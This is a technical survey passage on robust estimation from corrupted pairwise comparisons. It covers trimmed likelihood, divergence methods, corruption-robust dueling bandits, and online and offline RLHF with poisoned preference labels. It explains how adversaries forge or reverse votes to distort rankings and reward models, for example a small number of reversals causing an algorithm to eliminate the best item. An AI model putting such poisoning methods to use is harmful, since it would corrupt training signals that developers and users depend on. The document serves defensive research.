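Σ_{n in S} −log P(result n | θ)

over both the scores θ and the set S, which must contain (1 − ε)N comparisons. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to drop 50 comparisons out of 1,000, so nobody tries them all. The usual algorithm alternates instead:

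1. Fit the scores to all the comparisons.
2. Compute the probability of each result under the fitted scores, and keep the (1 − ε)N most probable.
3. Refit the scores to the comparisons kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops improving.

Each step is easy, and neither can make the fit worse, so the algorithm converges, but only to a stationary point, where no small change in the scores improves the fit to the comparisons kept. Suppose A has beaten B 52 times in 100 and ε is 10%. The ordinary fit puts A slightly ahead, so the algorithm discards ten of B's wins and stops at a record of 52–38, with A ahead by 0.31. If it starts with B ahead, it discards ten of A's wins and stops at 42–48, with B ahead by 0.13. The 52–38 solution has the higher likelihood, but the algorithm can't reach it from the 42–48 solution.

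### When a stationary point is good enough

*Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) proves that under certain conditions every such stopping point is close to the truth. The adversary can inspect the data and replace up to a fraction ε of the labels, but can't change the inputs, which here are the pairs chosen for comparison. For yes-or-no labels, the error in the coefficients is at most of order ε log(1/ε), and no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than ε. Earlier efficient methods for this kind of regression only guaranteed an error of order √ε, though they assumed less about the inputs. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the new bound is 0.046 and the earlier one is 0.1.

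The proof uses the fact that a false result survives trimming only if the fitted model makes it at least as probable as every honest result the algorithm removed. The surviving false results are therefore fairly plausible under the model, and plausible results have little influence on the fit. The remaining honest results still favour the true coefficients, because with enough data any large subset of the honest results has nearly the same averages as the full set.

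The conditions are restrictive. The corruption fraction must be below a small constant that the theorem doesn't specify, and N must be at least of order d/ε², where d is the number of coefficients. With 100 items and ε = 1%, that is about a million comparisons. The inputs must also be spread out, so that no coefficient depends on only a handful of data points. A plain Bradley–Terry fit with many items fails this condition, because corrupting a small fraction of the comparisons can change every result for one item.

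Shared features limit the damage from false labels. If a reward model scores responses using ten features of the text, almost every comparison carries some information about every coefficient, so a small share of false labels can't dominate the estimate of any coefficient. Mandal and colleagues therefore use trimmed likelihood in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system against a reward learned from comparisons.

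Awasthi and colleagues extend the result to an adversary who can replace the inputs as well, for example by inventing comparisons between pairs of its choice. They first filter out unusual inputs, which requires knowing how the uncorrupted inputs vary together.

### Eighty wins to twenty

Suppose A wins 80 of 100 honest comparisons with B, so the fitted gap between their scores is log 4, or 1.39. An analyst who fears 20% corruption runs trimmed likelihood with ε = 0.2. Each of A's wins has a fitted probability of 0.8 and each loss has 0.2, so the algorithm discards all 20 losses, leaving an 80–0 record and an infinite estimated gap.

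Less trimming does less damage, but it still widens the gap. Dropping 5% of the results leaves 80–15 and a gap of 1.67, and dropping 10% leaves 80–10 and a gap of 2.08. The method assumes that false results are upsets. If an adversary has reversed ten of A's wins, so that the record is 70–30, trimming 10% gives a gap of 1.25, much better than the untrimmed 0.85. But if the adversary has instead turned ten of A's losses into wins, the record is 90–10, and trimming removes all ten of A's remaining losses.

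Čížek (2006) proves in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models* that this bias is general. At the true scores, a favourite wins a share p of its comparisons, and each win has a pull of 1 − p. Each loss has a pull of −p, and losses make up the remaining share 1 − p, so the total pulls from wins and losses cancel at p(1 − p) each. If trimming removes the losses and keeps the wins, the pulls no longer cancel, and the true scores stop being a solution no matter how much honest data there is. This is consistent with the bound of Awasthi and colleagues, which allows an error of order ε log(1/ε) that never shrinks with more data.

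Statisticians call the infinite estimate a case of separation. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) gives an example from a survey about trips to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had also visited it that year, so the fitted effect of paying has no finite value. In comparison data, separation means that Ford's condition fails, and trimming can cause this by removing all of an item's losses. A ridge penalty, which discourages large scores, keeps the estimate finite, as does the cap on the coefficients in the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues. But with a record of 80–0, the penalty or cap determines the size of the estimated gap in scores.

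### Linking the pair to a third item

Suppose item A has beaten item C 80–20 and item B 100–50, and B has beaten C 100–50. These 400 results fit the weights 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C perfectly. Trimming 5% removes the 20 least probable results, which are exactly A's losses to C.

This time the gap between A and C stays finite because the comparisons with B limit it, but it still rises from 1.39 to 2.00. This is worse than trimming 5% of the isolated pair, since all the trimmed comparisons now come from the most lopsided pair in the graph. The problem is detectable in the trimmed fit, which predicts that A should have lost about ten of the 80 remaining comparisons with C, when A lost none.

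If each pair has many votes, the analyst can trim whole records instead of single votes. An 80–20 record then stays or goes as a unit, and the algorithm can't pick out its losses. Čížek mentions data with many observations at every point as the one exception to his result. The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues also covers this case, with each record of m comparisons as one data point. If a fraction ε of the records is corrupt, the error bound is of order

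ε √(log(m/ε) log(1/ε)/m).

With ε = 5% and m = 100, this is about a sixth of the bound for m = 1. But a record with one false vote now uses up as much of the budget as a record with 100.

### Trimming without looking at who won

Čížek's remedy is to choose which comparisons to trim without using their outcomes. For each comparison, he takes the probability of an upset, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and drops the comparisons where it is lowest. Wins and losses on the same pair are then kept or dropped together, so their opposing effects on the estimates still cancel and, under his conditions, the estimates converge to the true values.

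For a ranking, this amounts to ignoring mismatches. It protects against forged upsets over strong favourites, but it discards the honest results of those matches. If strong and weak items meet only in mismatches, dropping those matches would split the comparison graph in two.

### Density power divergence

Rather than keep or drop a comparison, an estimator can shrink its pull gradually. Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, do this with the density power divergence, a measure of the distance between a model and the data. A constant α ≥ 0 controls how strongly it discounts improbable results. For one comparison with a predicted win probability p for item i, the loss is

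V = p^{1+α} + (1 − p)^{1+α} − (1 + 1/α) q^α,

where q is the predicted probability of the actual result, so q = p if i won and 1 − p if i lost.

To find the pull, differentiate with respect to the score gap, using the fact that p changes at the rate p(1 − p). The first two terms contribute (1 + α) p(1 − p)[p^α − (1 − p)^α]. If i won, the last term contributes −(1 + α) p^α (1 − p). Adding these, changing the sign and dividing by 1 + α gives

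(1 − p)[p(1 − p)^α + (1 − p)p^α].

If i lost, the same steps give −p times the same bracket. Both cases fit the single formula

(y − p) × [p(1 − p)^α + (1 − p)p^α],

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The estimate is the set of scores at which these pulls sum to zero for every item. At α = 0 the bracket equals 1 and the method is maximum likelihood.

| Favourite's win probability | Pull of an upset, maximum likelihood | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
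|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

At α = 0.5, an upset against a 95% favourite has about 0.7 times as much influence on the scores as a result between equals. As the favourite gets stronger, the influence of an upset first grows and then falls back towards zero, which statisticians call redescending. If other comparisons firmly establish A as a 99% favourite over D, and somebody forges ten wins for D over A, those wins have as much influence as 20 results between equals under maximum likelihood, but only as much as three at α = 0.5.

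The bracket depends on how lopsided the pair is, not on who won. For a 95% favourite, it shrinks the contribution of an expected win from 0.05 to 0.013 and that of an upset by the same factor. Honest wins and losses therefore still cancel at the true scores, and the method avoids the bias of ordinary trimming. On an isolated pair, the bracket is the same for every comparison, so it drops out of the equation. An 80–20 record then gives an estimated score difference of log 4 for any α, whether or not the record was forged.

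The three-item example shows how much this helps when pairs are linked. The true gap between A and C is 1.39, and an adversary can reverse 20 of their results, or 5% of all the data.

| A–C record | Corruption | Maximum likelihood | Trimmed likelihood, ε = 5% | Density power, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | None | 1.39 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 60–40 | 20 of A's wins reversed | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
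| 100–0 | 20 of A's losses reversed | 2.09 | 2.50 | 1.94 |

The density power estimate does not distort the scores on clean data, but it corrects very little of the damage from an attack. After the attack on A's wins, the fitted model gives A only a 70% chance of beating C, so the estimate discounts the false votes hardly more than the honest ones. Trimming does much better in that row because the false results are upsets, but in the other two rows it does worse than no correction. A seller who wants to move a product from fifth place to fourth can forge wins over its nearest rivals, and the bracket discounts those votes least.

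### γ-divergence and a score from forecasting

Hayashi and Eguchi (2025), in *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, compare this method, under the name β-divergence, with a close relative called γ-divergence. It first sharpens the predicted probability from p to

p_γ = p^{1+γ} / (p^{1+γ} + (1 − p)^{1+γ}),

and then uses the loss −(1/γ) p_γ^{γ/(1+γ)} when i has won, with the corresponding expression when i has lost. In the Bradley–Terry model, sharpening is the same as multiplying the score gap by 1 + γ. Differentiating again gives y − p times a factor that treats both items alike:

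[p(1 − p)]^γ / (p^{1+γ} + (1 − p)^{1+γ})^{(1+2γ)/(1+γ)}.

At γ = 0.5, an upset at p = 0.95 has a pull of 0.23 and a result between equals has a pull of 0.40, close to the figures for density power divergence at α = 0.5. For wins and losses, both divergences are therefore ways to set how fast mismatches are discounted. Like density power divergence, γ-divergence still estimates a score difference of log 4 for an isolated pair with an 80–20 split.

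Hayashi and Eguchi also found that negative values of γ can be useful. An outlier's influence stays bounded when γ is above 0 or below −1, and at γ = −2 the method minimises the Brier score, the average of (y − p)², which is widely used to grade forecasts. Density power divergence at α = 1 minimises the same quantity. They suggest the link had gone unnoticed because earlier work began with continuous data, for which a negative γ may not give a finite loss.

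The main simulation, repeated 1,000 times, used 400 observations with two features and replaced 5% to 20% of the labels with draws from the reversed model, as if some raters had answered backwards. In one setting with 20% contamination, maximum likelihood classified 80.82% of new cases correctly and the best divergence method 80.95%. The other gains were about as small or smaller.

The experiment was a mild test because randomly flipped answers mostly shrink the coefficients towards zero, which does little harm to a classifier's accuracy in predicting the likelier outcome. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure whether the robust methods recovered the size of the score gaps, which a Bradley–Terry analysis usually needs.

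Neither loss is convex, so these methods can also stop at the wrong answer. When the score difference is large in either direction, the factor is nearly zero, and an algorithm that starts there barely moves. The maximum likelihood fit is a sensible starting point, provided that the corruption hasn't reversed the sign of the fitted difference.

### What robustness costs on clean data

When the data are uncorrupted, maximum likelihood is the most precise method in large samples, and any robust alternative loses some of that precision. Čížek measured the loss for symmetric trimming, dropping 25 observations from each sample of 100. He also tried a compromise that uses the trimmed fit only to compute weights. It gives equal weight to all observations with an upset probability above 10% and reduces the weight of the others in proportion to that probability. The table shows mean squared errors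 over 500 simulations.

| Data | Maximum likelihood | Symmetric trimming | Weighted likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| 5% moderate outliers | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 5% extreme outliers | 2.04 | 1.04 | 0.38 |

On clean data, symmetric trimming has almost four times the error of maximum likelihood, and it is still less accurate with moderate outliers. The weighted version has about a third more error than maximum likelihood on clean data, but its error hardly changes as outliers increase, so it looks like a far better choice.

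Density power divergence loses even less efficiency in many designs. Suppose that all the other scores are known, and that item A plays half its comparisons against equals and half as a 95% favourite. By Ghosh and Basu's variance formula, the estimate of A's score at α = 0.5 is 94% as efficient as maximum likelihood, so maximum likelihood needs 94 comparisons to match the precision this estimate reaches with 100. At α = 1 the efficiency is 90%. If every comparison is between equals, the efficiency is 100% for any α, because the bracketed factor is constant and cancels. Ghosh and Basu's published tables report about 71% and 50% for nearly even data. Those figures equal the bracketed factor at p = 0.5, so it seems that the factor was not cancelled as it should have been. They make the method look much less efficient than it is.

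### Choosing α or ε

A larger α makes the estimator more robust but less efficient, as *Robust and Adaptive Functional Logistic Regression* (2023) notes for a related model, and the right balance depends on the amount of corruption. Some automatic rules for choosing α don't suit comparisons. For example, the criterion in *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence* (2021) uses derivatives with respect to the observed value, which are undefined when that value can only be a win or a loss.

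Robust statisticians commonly choose the tuning constant that gives 95% efficiency on clean data. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, argue that this makes little sense for an analyst who expects a fixed share of bad data. They study measurements with a centre and a spread. In the Huber estimator, a point's influence levels off as it moves away from the centre, so the estimate stays bounded under one-sided contamination but converges to the wrong value. In the Tukey estimator, the influence returns to zero, so the estimate can converge to the right value if the bad points lie far enough from the good ones and the estimate of the spread converges. A comparison has only two possible results, so a false vote can never lie far outside the range of honest votes. The nearest equivalent is an upset in an extreme mismatch, but false votes in close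 matches don't stand out in this way.

One practical check is to fit the scores at several values of α. If the model is right and the data are uncorrupted, every α estimates the same scores, so a large change in the estimates is a sign of corruption or a bad model. A small change is only weak evidence that neither problem is present. In the 60–40 row of the three-item example, the estimate moves only from 0.83 to 0.85, while the true gap is 1.39.

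For trimmed likelihood, ε is both the assumed amount of corruption and the amount of data the analyst discards. Too small an ε leaves false results in the data, while too large an ε removes genuine upsets and exaggerates the differences between scores. The single-pair example is reason enough not to choose a large ε just to be safe.

### Few versions made for comparisons

Few researchers have adapted these estimators to paired comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues described their 2020 paper as initiating the study of robustness under the Bradley–Terry model, nearly seventy years after Bradley and Terry's article. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists ranking from comparisons as a future direction for methods that handle contaminated rows and columns of a data matrix. In a ranking, these would be items whose records are entirely unreliable.

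The closest divergence-based method comes from AI training. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The modified method, Hölder-DPO, uses a family of divergences that includes both density power and γ-divergence. The paper proves that the method's influence function redescends, so an extremely improbable label has almost no effect on the trained model. It also uses the fitted model to identify labels that look reversed.

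## Dueling bandits: choosing what to compare while some feedback is false

All the estimators so far work on comparisons collected in advance. A search engine or chatbot that learns from its users, however, uses earlier results to choose what to compare next. A false result can then bias the scores and also steer the program away from the comparisons that would have corrected them.

Computer scientists call this the dueling bandit problem. A bandit is a slot machine, and the ordinary bandit problem is to find the best-paying of several machines while playing them. In the dueling version there are K items, and in each of T rounds the program picks two, shows them to a rater and learns which one won. Most of the theory assumes only that one item, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model.

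For any item i other than the best, let the shortfall Δ_i be the probability that the best item beats i, minus ½. The regret of a round is the average shortfall of the two items shown, so it is zero only when the program shows the best item against itself. The program has to compare inferior items to find the best one, but each such comparison adds to the total regret. With honest feedback, good algorithms keep this total proportional to log T.

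The adversary's budget is again the total corruption C. In the original model, C includes results that the adversary reverses on pairs the program then doesn't pick.

### How 280 false results can ruin a million rounds

Many early algorithms eliminate an item as soon as it is clearly losing. In their 2021 paper on dueling bandits, Agarwal and colleagues show how little corruption an adversary needs to exploit this. Suppose there are two items, A beats B 60% of the time, and T is a million. The adversary reverses a third of A's wins, which lowers A's win rate to 40%, so the data look exactly as they would if B were the better item. Ignoring constants, the algorithm needs about (log T)/Δ² ≈ 1,400 comparisons to become confident that B is better. It then eliminates A, so the adversary doesn't need to corrupt any more comparisons.

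The attack takes about 280 reversals. From then on, the program compares B with itself, adding 0.1 to its regret each round, for a total of nearly 100,000. Without the attack, its regret would have been about 70. In a fixed dataset of a million comparisons between A and B, the same 280 reversals would lower A's win rate from 60% to 59.97%.

Algorithms that never eliminate an item can also fail. Agarwal and colleagues break two that compare apparent losers less and less often. Both choose their pairs by a fixed rule, so the adversary can work out when A and B will be compared and reverse results only then.

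### Random challengers and a short memory

The algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues propose, Winner Isolation With Recourse, therefore chooses at random and gives every item a way back. It works in epochs, each generally several times as long as the one before:

1. Keep one item as the anchor, and in each round compare it with a randomly drawn challenger.
2. If the challenger now leads the anchor over all their meetings so far, make it the new anchor.
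3. At the end of the epoch, estimate each item's shortfall from that epoch's results alone.
4. In the next epoch, draw each item with probability inversely proportional to the square of its estimated shortfall.

Because the adversary can't predict the challenger, most of its reversals fall on pairs that the program doesn't compare. Reversing C results in an epoch of N rounds shifts an estimated shortfall by at most about 2C/N, so the shift shrinks as epochs get longer. The program also discards the old estimates in the next epoch. Even an item with the worst possible record gets some comparisons in every epoch.

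The anchor is there because the Condorcet assumption allows the other items to beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so comparing two of them may reveal nothing about the best item. Comparing every item with the anchor, which is the current favourite, avoids most of these wasted rounds.

The algorithm doesn't need to know C. With high probability, and up to constants and minor logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

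K²C/Δ_min + Σ_i (K²/Δ_i²) log(K/Δ_i) + Σ_i (log T)/Δ_i,

where Δ_min is the smallest shortfall and C counts only reversals of comparisons that involve the best item. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that some regret of order C is unavoidable. In the two-item example, an adversary with C reversals can make A look like B for about C/(2Δ) rounds. No algorithm can tell during those rounds which item is really better, and each wrong choice costs about Δ.

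However, the upper bound is much larger than C. With ten items, shortfalls of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 1,000, its first term is a million, while always showing inferior items would give a regret of only 100,000. The algorithm's constants are also large. At a 5% failure probability, its first epoch, in which all challengers are equally likely, would last about 1.3 million rounds.

### Two bandit algorithms playing each other

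*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gives a far better bound with a much simpler design. One ordinary bandit algorithm picks the left-hand item and another picks the right-hand one. Each receives a loss of 1 when its item loses and 0 when it wins.

Suppose the two algorithms pick items i and j. One of them must lose, so their losses add up to 1. If each had instead played the best item against the same opponent, their expected losses would have been ½ − Δ_j and ½ − Δ_i, which add up to 1 − Δ_i − Δ_j. Their combined regret is therefore Δ_i + Δ_j, exactly twice the regret of the duel, so any guarantee for the ordinary algorithms carries over to the dueling problem.

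Each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing its choices, so an item's chance of winning changes too, whereas most fast bandit algorithms assume that it stays fixed. Saha and Gaillard therefore use a "best-of-both-worlds" algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin, whose regret is at most of order √(KT) for any sequence of losses and of order log T when one item is consistently best. It picks items at random, and an item's probability of being picked falls as its estimated loss grows but never reaches zero. To keep the estimates unbiased, the algorithm divides each observed loss by the probability of having picked that item.

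Corruption fits into this scheme almost for free, because C reversals can change the difference between the measured regret and the true regret by at most C. The proof pays this price twice, and the expected regret is at most

Σ_i (4 log T + 12)/Δ_i + 4 log T + 1/Δ_min + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C.

In the ten-item example this comes to about 8,100, of which corruption accounts for 2,000. The algorithm doesn't need to know C either. The older result has the advantage of holding with high probability, while the newer one limits only the average over many runs.

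Saha and Gaillard tested their algorithm on ten items from the Bradley–Terry model, with 20% and 40% of results reversed at random. It had lower regret than four standard methods, but they did not test Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm. Random flips are also a mild test, because the best item still wins most often at a 40% rate. The theorem is not useful at that rate, since 2C would be 80% of T.

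Both designs update after every vote, but companies often collect votes in batches. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) gives a bound for ordinary bandits in which the corruption term grows from C to C × T^{1/(M+3)} when T rounds are split into M batches. With a million rounds in three batches, the term is ten times as large.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

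A chatbot can't treat every possible answer as a separate item. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) describes each answer to each prompt by d known features and assumes that its score is a weighted sum of them, with d weights that the program has to learn. In each round the program receives a prompt, picks two answers and receives a vote between them, which follows the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. Regret is now the amount by which each of the two answers scores below the best answer, added together.

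The adversary is stronger here. It sees the chosen pair and the true vote before deciding whether to reverse the vote, and it can reverse up to C votes.

Their algorithm, RCDB, fits the feature weights by maximum likelihood, with each comparison multiplied by

min(1, α/u),

where α is a constant and u measures how uncertain the fitted model is about the score difference between the two answers. If earlier comparisons say little about the features on which the answers differ, u is large. The likelihood has little curvature in that direction, so a single vote can move the estimate a long way. The program also seeks out such pairs, because it picks the pair with the highest total estimated score plus a bonus for uncertainty. Without the weights, it would keep asking the questions on which a false answer does the most harm.

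The weights limit the error from one reversal to α, measured on the scale of the model's uncertainty, so C reversals add at most αC. Di and colleagues make α proportional to √d/C, which keeps this total about as large as the sampling error. With d = 10 and C = 1,000, a comparison gets a weight of about 0.03 if earlier comparisons in the same direction have a total weight of 100, and about 0.3 if their total is 10,000. It gets full weight only when the total reaches 100,000, which takes about 200,000 comparisons.

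Like symmetric trimming, this scheme ignores who won, so it doesn't exaggerate score gaps. But it learns more slowly, because it also gives less weight to honest votes in little-explored directions.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

(d√T + dC)/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into win probabilities. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order (d√T + dC)/κ, so no method can do better for every such curve. With T a million, d = 10 and C = 1,000, both d√T and dC are 10,000. Corruption starts to dominate when C exceeds √T, which here is 0.1% of the votes.

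Dividing by κ makes these numbers much larger. If the most lopsided pair has a 95% favourite, the logistic curve has a slope of 0.0475 there, and the bound rises from 20,000 to about 420,000. The worst possible regret would be about 5.9 million, so the guarantee still means something, but at C = 27,000, or 2.7% of the votes, it no longer does. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

The lower bound uses a specially constructed curve whose slope is κ even when the two answers are equally good. For the logistic curve, a second version of the algorithm removes κ from the main √T term, because an algorithm that is learning well mostly compares good answers with each other, where the slope is close to ¼. But κ remains in the corruption term, because an adversary who sees the pair can reverse only comparisons in which one answer is much better than the other.

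### What the adversary gains by seeing the pair first

The corruption term is 2C in Saha and Gaillard's bound but at least of order dC here, and the timing of the attack explains much of the difference. Suppose one of ten items beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the others are evenly matched. To make the best item look no better than the others, an adversary must reverse a sixth of its wins, or 10% of its results.

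If the adversary sees each pair before acting, it can use reversals only when the best item is being compared. A budget of 1,000 reversals then lasts for 10,000 comparisons of that item, during which all ten items look equal. A program that spreads its comparisons evenly needs about 50,000 rounds to exhaust the budget, with a total regret of about 4,500. If the adversary must act before the program randomly chooses a pair, it has to corrupt all nine of the best item's pairs in every round. The same budget then runs out after about 1,100 rounds, and the regret is at most about 110.

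A lower bound of order dC also holds for ordinary bandits whose rewards depend on d features. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) matches this bound even when a second adversary chooses the rewards, provided the program knows C.

Knowing C matters much more against this kind of adversary. RCDB needs it to set α. If C is unknown, the analyst uses a chosen tolerance C̄ instead. The regret is then of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ as long as C stays below C̄, but may grow in proportion to T if C exceeds it. Setting C̄ = √T does not increase the order of the regret. In the example, raising the tolerance from 1,000 to 10,000 reversals increases the regret bound from 20,000 to 110,000 before dividing by κ, even if every vote is honest.

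A better algorithm can't avoid this choice. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He and others that no algorithm can be nearly optimal on uncorrupted data and also keep its regret below order T when C is much larger than √T. General methods for adapting to an unknown C work only against an adversary who acts before seeing which pair the algorithm chose.

| Method | When the adversary acts | What the program must know about C | Regret due to corruption |
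|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Before the program picks a pair | Nothing | K²C/Δ_min |
| Saha and Gaillard | Before the program picks a pair | Nothing | 2C |
| Di and colleagues | After seeing the pair and the true vote | An upper limit | dC/κ |

### Human errors that fade

Ordinary users aren't adversaries, and they often get better at judging with experience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, model this by shifting the score difference in round t by an error of at most a constant times t^{ρ−1}, where ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.75, this limit falls to a tenth of its starting value by round 10,000 and to about 3% by round one million. The errors can be as harmful as possible within the limit, and their total over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ.

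Cheng and colleagues prove that regret of order d × max(√T, T^ρ) is unavoidable under this restriction, even if the program is given ρ. This is the same order as the known lower bounds for arbitrary corruption with the same total. As the errors shrink, they can hide only smaller differences in quality. But an error of size T^{ρ−1} in every round can still hide a difference of about that size, and missing it for T rounds adds about T^ρ to the regret.

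Fading does allow a matching algorithm in a harder setting, where the options form a continuous range and their value is an unknown curved function with a single peak. The algorithm, RoSMID, compares its current choice with a nearby one in a random direction and takes a small step based on the result, or a smaller one when ρ is above ½. If ρ = ½ and T is a million, the regret is of order 1,000 for each dimension of the options. If the errors have the same total but needn't fade, the best guarantee from the same analysis is of order T^{2/3}, or 10,000. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether that difference is real or due to a weakness in the proof.

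Not knowing ρ forces a tradeoff here too. A step size that protects against more corruption makes RoSMID slower on honest data, and this loss is provably unavoidable for this algorithm. In simulations with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, RoSMID's regret grew no faster than predicted. Sparring, an older heuristic that also sets two bandit algorithms against each other, did about as well, though it has no guarantee.

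### Attacks on online RLHF

In online RLHF, raters compare whole sequences of actions, and the program uses their votes to improve its behaviour as it goes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives a guarantee against an adversary who sees each true vote and can reverse up to C votes. Raters compare each new sequence only once with a fixed reference, so the program can't expose a false vote by repeating a comparison, as an earlier defence did. The method uses Di and colleagues' weights and needs an upper limit on C.

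Its goal is to make the worst outcomes as good as possible, measured by the average result in the worst share s of cases. With known dynamics, the regret over T episodes is at most of order

(d/κ)√(T/s) + dC/(κs).

When the goal is the average over the worst fifth of cases instead of all cases, the first term is √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large and the corruption term is five times as large. False votes do more harm because an adversary can concentrate them on the rare bad outcomes that determine this average.

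Ni and Lai simulated a small two-step problem with 6,000 episodes, 20 reversed votes and four kinds of attack. Their method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all votes equally. A third version, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either because it explored less. However, its stated uncertainty became unreliable as the attacks grew, whereas the robust method has a valid guarantee. With 80 reversals, the third version's confidence region failed to contain the true reward throughout the run in every trial.

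Feedback often comes from several sources, such as human raters and AI judges. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) assume that M sources vote in each of T episodes and that each source's win probabilities deviate from the ideal ones by at most ω in total. Their algorithm's regret is of order √(T/M) + ω, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than constants and logarithmic factors. Pooling the votes as if they were all unbiased can lead to regret as large as ω√T. With a million episodes, 25 sources and ω = 100, the two regret values are 300 and 100,000, ignoring constants.

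This is the strongest of the recent results when the bias is small or temporary. But a judge that always overstates one side's chances by one percentage point uses up a budget of 10,000 over a million episodes, and the regret can then grow in proportion to T. Adding more sources doesn't help if they all share the bias.

Votes can also arrive late, so the program has to choose new pairs before it knows the results of earlier ones. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) extends weighted estimation to feedback that is both delayed and corrupted, and proves upper and lower bounds on regret.

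## Learning a policy from corrupted comparisons: guarantees for offline RLHF

In offline RLHF, developers learn a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, from a fixed set of previously collected comparisons, some of which may be false. Unlike in the online setting, they can't collect more comparisons when the evidence is thin. Learning a policy is riskier than fitting scores, because training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour the fitted reward overrates.

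Mandal and colleagues gave the first proven guarantees for this problem in 2024 and revised them in 2026. Each of their N data points consists of two behaviour sequences of H steps, such as two runs of a robot, and a label for the one a rater preferred. Every action in every situation has d known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The rater's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the total reward of a sequence as its score. Under strong contamination, the adversary can change the labels of up to εN data points, the features of their sequences, or both. Altered features can distort both the estimated rewards and the estimated effects of actions, because both are learned from the same data. The aim is a small suboptimality gap, the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one.

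### Coverage

The guarantee depends on coverage, or how well the data represent the behaviour the analyst wants to judge. Suppose a robot's reward depends on its speed and its noise, but in 99% of pairs the two runs were equally loud. The weight on noise can then be estimated only from the other 1% of pairs, and an adversary who can corrupt ε = 1% of the data can rewrite all of them. An item with very few opponents in a comparison graph is vulnerable for the same reason.

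Uniform coverage rules this out by requiring the feature differences between paired sequences to vary by at least some amount ξ in every direction. The theorem of Mandal and colleagues requires ξ to be at least 5ε, which gets harder to satisfy as features are added because the variation is shared among more directions. If no feature difference is longer than 1, then ξ can't exceed 1/d in a one-step problem with d features, as Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) point out in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. The condition therefore allows at most 2% corruption with ten features and 0.02% with 1,000.

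When coverage is uniform, the procedure of Mandal and colleagues is fairly direct:

1. Split the data at random into three parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate how the feature differences vary together, with a covariance estimator that tolerates corrupted points.
3. Rescale the second part so that honest differences have about the same spread in every direction, and filter out the ones that stand out. This limits an adversary who plants comparisons with extreme features.
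4. Fit the reward weights to what remains by trimmed likelihood.
5. Give the fitted reward and the third part of the data to a reinforcement learning routine that also tolerates corruption, and return the policy it finds.

### Pessimism where the data are thin

Real datasets rarely cover every direction. The fitted reward may then be badly wrong about behaviour that hardly appears in the data, and a policy optimised for it may favour that behaviour. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a confidence set of plausible rewards. They prove that the fitted reward's average log-likelihood per comparison exceeds the true reward's by at most 6εH√d, plus sampling error. The set contains every reward whose average log-likelihood is within that margin of the fitted reward's, and the analyst looks for the policy with the best worst case over the set. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the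 analyst measures each policy against a fixed reference policy.

The margin can be very wide. With ten steps, ten features and ε = 1%, it is about 1.9. Under a reward of zero for everything, each comparison is a coin toss with a log loss of only log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the confidence set always contains this reward. No policy is better than the reference under it, so the reference has the best worst case and pessimism gives the analyst no reason to change anything. The zero reward can drop out of the set only when ε is below about 0.37%.

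In this linear setting, the highest total reward that any policy can earn is a convex function of the reward weights, so a program can find the worst reward in the set by stepping downhill. Each step requires the slope, but the robust learning routine returns only a policy and an estimate of its value. One algorithm estimates the slope by perturbing the weights at random and comparing the resulting values. The perturbations must be large enough that the differences are larger than the errors in the values, but small enough that they still measure the local slope. With the best perturbation size, an error of √ε in the values becomes an error of ε^(1/4) in the result. The algorithm calls the learning routine on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ times, which is about three trillion in the example.

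A second algorithm uses a new learning routine that also returns the average features of its policy. Total reward is a weighted sum of these averages, so they are its gradient with respect to the weights. The error is of order √ε, and the number of calls to the routine grows only as 1/ε.

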